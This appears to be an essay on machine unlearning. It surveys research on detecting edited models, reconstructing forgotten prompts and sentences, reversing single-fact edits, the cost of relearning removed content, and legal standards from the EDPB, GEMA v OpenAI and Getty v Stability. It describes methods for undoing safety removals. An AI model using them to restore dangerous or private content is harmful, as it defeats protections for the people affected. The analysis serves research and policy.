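People can detect that a language model has been edited even without the base model to compare. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier on responses from original and unlearned models. It distinguished the two with more than 90% accuracy, even on questions unrelated to the removed material, and larger models were easier to detect. According to their conference poster, the signs were clearest in a model's internal activations, which a customer who sees only the text cannot access. This kind of test shows that somebody edited the model, but not what they removed.

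Refusals can show what is missing. Many unlearning methods train a model to decline questions about the removed content, so a tester can ask about many subjects and see where the refusals cluster. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates this search. The program takes questions that the model still answers, such as where an author was born, and substitutes other names. It starts with a wide range of names, then concentrates on those that draw the most refusals.

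In tests with one forgotten target, the program found the right name, or pair of names, in every run, across three data sets, three language models and three unlearning methods. On the largest data set it needed at most 5,000 questions, although there were more than 800,000 possible combinations of name and question. It then reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the data set, but about a third or more of its guesses were questions the model had never unlearned.

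The usual tests of unlearning would have missed this problem, because they check only whether the model still gives the removed answer. On one data set, models unlearned with NPO gave answers that shared no words with the removed ones, but the program still rebuilt 96% of the questions. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that refuses to discuss a particular patient and a particular illness. The refusal suggests a connection between them even if the model never states one.

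The program depends on having the forgotten name among its candidates. It took its candidates from questions the model still answers, so a person who appears only in the removed material would be much harder to find. The program also needs the model to refuse in a distinctive way. JensUn, the edit that best resisted relearning, trains a model to answer "No idea", so a similar search would probably find JensUn's targets too, although Au and colleagues did not test this.

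Identifying what was removed from a model is harder when the model gives a plausible wrong answer. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) made Llama 2 7B forget one question at a time and checked that it still produced a believable answer. They then tried to pick out the forgotten question from five on the same topic, where a random guess is right 20% of the time. The table gives the results from an earlier version of the paper, *FUMA* by Mou, Deepak and colleagues.

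| Clue | Forgotten question identified (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads the answers | 22.5 |
| How improbable the model finds its own answers | 20.7 |
| Size of the weight changes that training on the question would cause | 34.6 |
| The same, comparing the edit's own layers with the rest | 99.0 |

The first two clues, which come from the model's outputs, were almost useless. The near-perfect result depended on the researchers having stored the edit in small add-on layers, separate from the original weights. A tester who can see those layers can switch them off and get the base model back. If a developer merged the add-on into the main weights, as is common, the tester could no longer compare the edited model with the base model and might do little better than the 34.6% in the third row.

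A developer can also leave such a gap deliberately. *ForgetMark* (2026) makes a model unlearn a small set of chosen answers, so that the owner can recognise a copy by the low probability it assigns to them. The owner knows which questions to ask, so this doesn't show that a stranger could find the gap.

### Rebuilding a text from two versions

Someone who has a language model from both before and after unlearning can compare the two to learn more than the topic of the removed text. *TRACE* (2026), a different method from TRACER, uses this comparison to rebuild the text without using any of it as a starting point.

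In many models, unlearning changes the input vectors of only those words that occur in the removed text. Comparing the two versions therefore gives a list of the words to use, although not their order. The program joins them into longer and longer sequences and looks for ones that were probable before the edit and improbable after it. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, so in simplified form the score is

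$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{perplexity after}-\text{perplexity before}}{\text{perplexity before}}$$

A removed sentence whose perplexity rose from 2 to 20 scores 9. An ordinary sentence whose perplexity rose from 2 to 2.1 scores 0.05, and so does gibberish whose perplexity rose from 5,000 to 5,250.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on sentences from news articles, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn eight of them at a time. The program recovered about 94% of the unlearned sentences in full. When it ignored the edited model's probabilities and looked for sequences to which the base model gave a high probability, it recovered 37.5%. The edit had in effect shown which of the base model's many memorised sentences to look for.

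These conditions favoured recovery, because the base model had trained on each sentence five times. In a smaller model unlearned with NPO, the program recovered 51% of the sentences after four rounds of training and 84% after six. Text that appeared only once in a model's original training would presumably be harder to recover.

Even retraining without the text does not fully prevent its recovery. *TRACE* reports that the method was far less effective after retraining but still rebuilt a small fraction of the sentences exactly. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) finds that retraining can expose the removed data when people can also see the earlier model's output probabilities. The words must come from the earlier model, and the retrained one helps only by showing where the two differ, just as an expurgated copy of a book shows a reader which passages to look up in a complete one.

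### Reading and reversing changes to single facts

Some methods change one fact in a language model without any further training. An editor might use one to replace "Olaf Scholz" with "Friedrich Merz" as the chancellor of Germany, or to replace a private detail with something harmless. The best-known method, ROME, treats one of the model's matrices as a table in which the vector $k$ for a subject looks up a value $Wk$. To make the matrix return a new value $v_*$ instead, it adds

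$$\Delta W=\frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k},\qquad r=v_*-Wk$$

where $C$ is a fixed matrix that describes how such vectors are usually distributed. Multiplying the change by $C$ cancels $C^{-1}$ and leaves $r\,k^\top$ divided by a number. Every row of that result is a multiple of $k$, so anyone who can subtract the old weights from the new ones can read off the direction of the subject's vector.

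Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, used this to identify the subjects of edits. When a related editing method changes many facts at once, the number of independent rows also shows how many it changed. On Llama 3 8B they recovered more than 99% of the subjects. For each subject, they then looked for the question on which the edited model had become much more certain, and put that question to the base model to get the original answer. As with TRACER, they needed both sets of weights and a list of candidates that included the right one.

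As a defence, they also propose adding decoys to the edit so that the change points to the wrong subjects. This can work only if someone comparing the weights can't tell the decoys from the real target.

An edit of this kind can be reversible even for someone who has only the edited model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reasoned that an edit has to be very strong to override the old answer. Any matrix $W'$ can be written as a sum of simple parts,

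$$W'=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

where $\sigma_i$ gives the size of each part and the largest come first. If the edit is unusually strong, it should be concentrated in the first few parts. They removed up to 15 of these and asked the model about the fact again. The table shows the best result for each model.

| Model | Original answer restored (%) | Edited answer remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5 | 1.3 |
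| GPT-J | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9 | 26.1 |

Nobody supplied the original answers, so the edited models must still have contained them. This is strong evidence that ROME hides an old fact instead of replacing it, at least when it has edited only one fact. The recovery method worked less well on the newer models, where the edit was spread over more of the parts.

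Youssef and colleagues also trained part of a model to identify the answer an editor had inserted, using the edited matrix, with 88% to 99% accuracy. This is less useful in practice than it looks, because the training used 600 known edits of the same model, and making those edits requires the original weights.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that edits to different facts depend on many of the same weights. They trained a single mask, which switches off chosen weights, to reverse a set of known edits, and it also reversed more than 70% of edits it had not been trained on. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%. Someone with such a mask could undo an edit without knowing which fact it had changed.

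### Removals with no earlier version to compare

Filtering content out before training avoids most of these problems, as long as the developer never releases a version trained on the unfiltered data. Nobody can then calculate $\Delta W$ or compare the model's answers with an earlier set. If the developer releases both versions, the results for retrained models suggest that differences between the two could still help identify the filtered material.

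Distilling an edited model into a new one, as Lee and colleagues did, should also defeat methods that subtract weights. But the new model learns to refuse too, so a search like Au and colleagues' might work as well on it as on the edited one.

People may notice a gap in what a model knows even without an earlier version to compare it with. Anyone who asked one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models about illnesses would soon see that medicine was missing. A tester could also compare such a model with similar ones from other developers, much as a reader of the Basel Talmud could find the censored passages by checking the earlier Venice edition.

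Small gaps are much harder to notice. Most models contain no information about most private individuals, so a missing person is not evidence of filtering. The same is true of an obscure fact. Filtering is therefore likely to hide the removal of a private person's data much better than the removal of a famous painter or a whole school subject.

The developer's own documents can still reveal what was removed. A published blocklist shows which terms the developer wanted to keep out of the model, and outside researchers need that kind of detail to check how well a filter works. Moonshot announced what it had filtered out for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Naming a subject as broad as cyberattacks reveals little, but a list of individual names would be as useful to a curious reader as the Index was to James.

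## How hard recovery must be for a removal to count

Even filtering cannot stop someone who has a model's weights from teaching the model the missing subject, so researchers who defend filtering judge a removal by how hard it is to undo. The opposing view is that a removal has failed if anyone can undo it, because undoing it gets easier over time and one person can share the result with everybody else.

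### Complete removal or costly recovery

On the strictest standard, such as Deeb and Roger's, the edited weights must reveal nothing about the removed content. A common variant allows a small tolerance. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, define it by comparing an edited model with one retrained without the content. Both procedures involve chance, so each could produce many different models. Let $\mu(B)$ be the probability that retraining produces a model in some set $B$, and $\nu(B)$ the probability that editing does. For every possible set, the definition requires

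$$\mu(B)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\nu(B)+\delta,\qquad \nu(B)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mu(B)+\delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely under editing than under retraining, or the reverse. If both are zero, editing is as good as retraining. Nobody can measure this difference directly for a large model, because doing so would take far too much computation.

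By this standard, even a perfect edit would make recovering the content only as expensive as teaching it to a model that never had it. Recovery often doesn't need to be that expensive. If a person can get the same content from a library for $50, an edit that makes recovery from the model cost $5,000 protects the content no better than one that makes it cost $500.

The reply about falling costs is easy to put in numbers. Suppose that recovery costs $c_0$ today, that the cost halves every $h$ years, and that the person a developer wants to stop can spend $b$. The removal then lasts for

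$$T=h\,\log_2\frac{c_0}{b}$$

If recovery costs \$100,000 and the cost halves every two years, the removal will stop someone with \$1,000 for about 13 years. Making recovery ten times as expensive adds less than seven years. If 100 people with \$1,000 each pool their money, they can afford the \$100,000 recovery now.

Sharing has undone removals from books too, as when printers collected the Talmud's censored passages and readers no longer needed the rare manuscripts.

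### What a would-be recoverer pays for

Computing is often the cheapest part of recovering removed content. O'Brien and colleagues' relearning run took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 if each rented for $3 an hour.

Suitable training data can cost much more, or it can be free. Experts may need months to write good text on a specialised subject, while anyone can download pictures in Van Gogh's style. Paying for data makes no sense for a private fact, because anyone who could train the model on a telephone number already knows the number. The threat to private facts comes from methods that don't require knowing the fact, such as rounding the model's weights or retraining it on other facts.

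Expertise matters mainly for the first recovery. Someone has to find a training method that works, but can then publish it as a program or a finished file. Jiang and colleagues restored erased concepts in FLUX with an add-on small enough to email. People who download such a file need almost no computing power, data or expertise of their own.

Anyone trying to recover the removed content still needs the model's weights. Computing gets steadily cheaper, but access to the weights changes all at once, when the developer publishes them or somebody steals them. A company can therefore manage with a weaker edit for as long as its weights stay private.

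### When another copy survives

A person who wants the removed content will take the cheapest route to it, so the protection an edit gives is

$$c=\min(c_{edited},\;c_{base},\;c_{elsewhere})$$

where the three terms are the costs of recovering the content from the edited model, getting it from the base model and finding it somewhere else. If the base model is free to download, $c$ is close to zero. A developer could raise $c_{edited}$ from ten minutes of computing to ten years without changing it.

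Stable Diffusion is in this position. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that a London judge, in a copyright case described below, found that its developer had offered the weights for download and that people in the UK had downloaded them. The developer can't recall those copies, any more than the Inquisition could recall Copernicus's book from owners outside Italy. A company that runs a model only on its own servers has more control. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4 in its German chatbot service in April 2025, and its customers had no copy of the weights to keep using.

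How well an old base model can substitute for an edited new one depends on the content removed. A telephone number is as useful from a 2022 model as from a new one. But someone who wants pictures of churches to the standard of the latest image models would gain less from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so removing churches from a new model can still be worthwhile if its base was never public.

Editing a later copy can also help people who never look for the original, such as users of an app built on the edited model. But if the aim is to hide a private person's name, publishing both versions may do harm, since TRACER could find the name by comparing them.

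### Removing data and preventing outputs

Removing data and preventing outputs are separate aims. Bogen and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that achieving either one does not guarantee the other.

Blocking a model's outputs doesn't remove the data. If a law required a developer to take a document out of the training data, stopping the model from quoting it would probably not be enough. In other cases, the law may only require blocking the output.

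Removing the data doesn't prevent the output either. In one of Bogen and colleagues' examples, a developer is asked to remove a person's records and retrains the model without them, but keeps those of similar people. A user then types in the person's address and other public details, and the model correctly infers something about the person's health that they wanted to hide.

A filter on the model's answers can catch some of these cases, but it has to recognise what it blocks. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must contain information about what he looks like, so that information remains in the system even if it has gone from the model.

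Bogen and colleagues conclude that judges and policymakers should expect imperfect results from a developer's best efforts. That is close to a standard based on how hard recovery is, but it leaves open how much effort is enough, which depends on the purpose of the removal.

### Privacy

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has come closest to writing down a standard for how hard recovery must be. The Irish regulator asked it when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer that trained a model unlawfully could in principle go on running it lawfully after making it anonymous.

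The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether or not the user meant to. Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. These depend on:

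- the training data, the model and the training procedure;
- the setting in which the developer releases or runs the model;
- other information that a person might already have;
- the cost and time needed to get more of it;
- present technology and how it is developing.

The last item partly answers the objection that costs fall. The standard is also strict, because it protects each person separately. A model that readily outputs one man's address is not anonymous, even if it reveals nothing about 999,999 other people. Filtering the model's answers protects only against extraction through queries, and the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well, including access that the developer never intended.

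The EDPB accepts that a regulator might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. If rounding a model's weights to 4 bits undoes an edit, the edit would probably fail for a public model but might pass for an internal one that nobody outside the company can alter. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant" and leaves regulators to decide case by case.

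Its test may not cover Bogen and colleagues' health example, because the conditions concern people whose data trained the model, and the developer had removed this person's data. The inference could still break other data protection rules, but better removal wouldn't prevent the inference.

### Copyright

Copyright protects the wording of a work, not the facts or ideas in it, so a model that works out a novel's plot from other sources is much less of a copyright problem than one that recites a chapter. Courts disagree on whether a model that can recite a work also contains a copy of it, including two that ruled a week apart in November 2025.

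The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to the regional court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot plain questions, such as what the words of a song were. The lyrics had all been in the model's training data, and the chatbot gave altered versions of them. It did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model.

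The court held that comparing such answers with the originals can prove that a model has memorised a text. It also held that memorised lyrics are a copy in the legal sense, because they are fixed in the model's parameters and a user can make them perceptible. Nobody has to identify a separate record of the song. The law firm Taylor Wessing's English translation (2025) describes the lyrics as "reproducibly fixed in the models".

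The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics in its models and, separately, to stop reproducing them in its chatbot's answers. An output filter might satisfy the order about answers but not the one about models. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court knew developers can't easily take training data out of a finished model but still made them responsible for preventing further infringement.

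In its ruling on answers, the court held OpenAI responsible because simple questions had produced the lyrics, but accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an infringing answer. How user effort affects the ruling on models is less clear. An edit that only hides the lyrics would remove the evidence GEMA relied on but might leave the words in the weights. Because simple questions were enough, the court didn't need to decide whether lyrics that return only after further training would also count as a copy.

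German scholars disagree about the ruling. Slides by the law professor Förster (2026) quote one who finds it convincing at its core and another who objects that a model's parameters don't represent any particular work.

The High Court (2025) in London had ruled the week before on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty had already dropped much of its case. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and it gave up its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The block was enough to end that part of the dispute, though it presumably doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded.

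The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK. The judge rejected it because the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). Training on the pictures had changed the model's weights, but she regarded the result as learned patterns and features.

The two rulings conflict less than this suggests. Getty hadn't tried to prove that the weights contained its pictures. It argued that it didn't need to, because making the weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Sookman, 2025). The judge replied that an infringing copy must be a copy. GEMA, by contrast, had shown the Munich court that the model output its lyrics. A British court with similar evidence about a particular photograph might rule differently than in Getty's case.

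In July 2026, the Munich court again found copies in a model, this time in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six songs. The court compared the copies to JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The comparison suggests that an imperfect recovery can still prove that a model holds a copy.

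None of these rulings is settled. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that the Suno judgment was not final when the court gave it, and that OpenAI's appeal was still pending then. In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025), and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. Even if Getty wins, Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the result to cover only the downloadable model, because the weights behind the web version never enter the UK. Also in November, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

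Copyright may need two standards for removal. For outputs, it is probably enough that ordinary users don't get song lyrics by asking, since a determined person can find them more easily on a website. But if the weights are a copy, the developer infringes by making or distributing them, however hard the lyrics are to extract.

### Dangerous knowledge

For dangerous knowledge, a natural measure of a removal is how much money and skill it takes to recover what was removed, because the developer wants to stop people from acting on the knowledge and most people who would do so have limited money and skill. This can usefully be compared with what it takes to learn the same thing from papers and teachers. If recovery from the model takes more, the model adds little to the danger.

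The argument about sharing is also strongest for weapons. An edit that keeps a song from 99% of users gives the songwriter most of what they wanted. If the edit removes information about a weapon, the remaining 1% may include all the people it was meant to stop, and one of them could publish the restored model. A developer therefore has to plan for the most capable person likely to try, and for everyone who might later download the result.

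Marino and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to "mitigate" that risk, and a draft code of practice lists cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of it. For a separate class of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine, the remaining risk must be "acceptable". Neither standard requires certainty, so a regulator could accept a removal that an expert can undo, if undoing it is hard enough and other safeguards are in place.

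Marino and colleagues also describe a much less demanding purpose for removal, which is to make a model more accurate. A developer who removes mislabelled examples for this purpose doesn't have to hide them from anyone, and removing only some of them may be enough if accuracy improves.

### Suitability for an audience

A developer who edits an image model for use in schools wants to keep pupils from coming across certain pictures. The edit can achieve this even if a teacher with the right software could bring the pictures back. The standard here is how often ordinary requests produce the content, including requests for something else. The model that drew a car when researchers asked for an airplane would fail this standard, although nobody was trying to recover anything.

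Much expurgation had a similar aim. The censors of *De revolutionibus* wanted astronomers to keep using the book but to understand that the Church allowed the earth's motion only as a hypothesis. A reader could know the original wording without defeating that aim. Even a single line through a passage, which left the words legible, showed him that the Church disapproved of them. By that measure, the correction worked in the copies whose owners made it and failed in most of the others.

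The censorship of the Basel Talmud worked better on ordinary readers than on scholars, who could consult the earlier Venice edition. Someone who owned only the Basel edition might never see the removed passages. The censorship therefore worked for a long time if the authorities wanted to keep the passages from most people, but it failed if they wanted to destroy them, because a single surviving earlier copy was enough to preserve them.

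For owners of Hebrew books in Italy, the practical standard was often whether they had the reviser's certificate. The certificate protected the owner but was weak evidence of what a reader could still find on the page. A developer's report that its edited model no longer answers direct questions is similarly weak evidence of what can still be recovered from the model.
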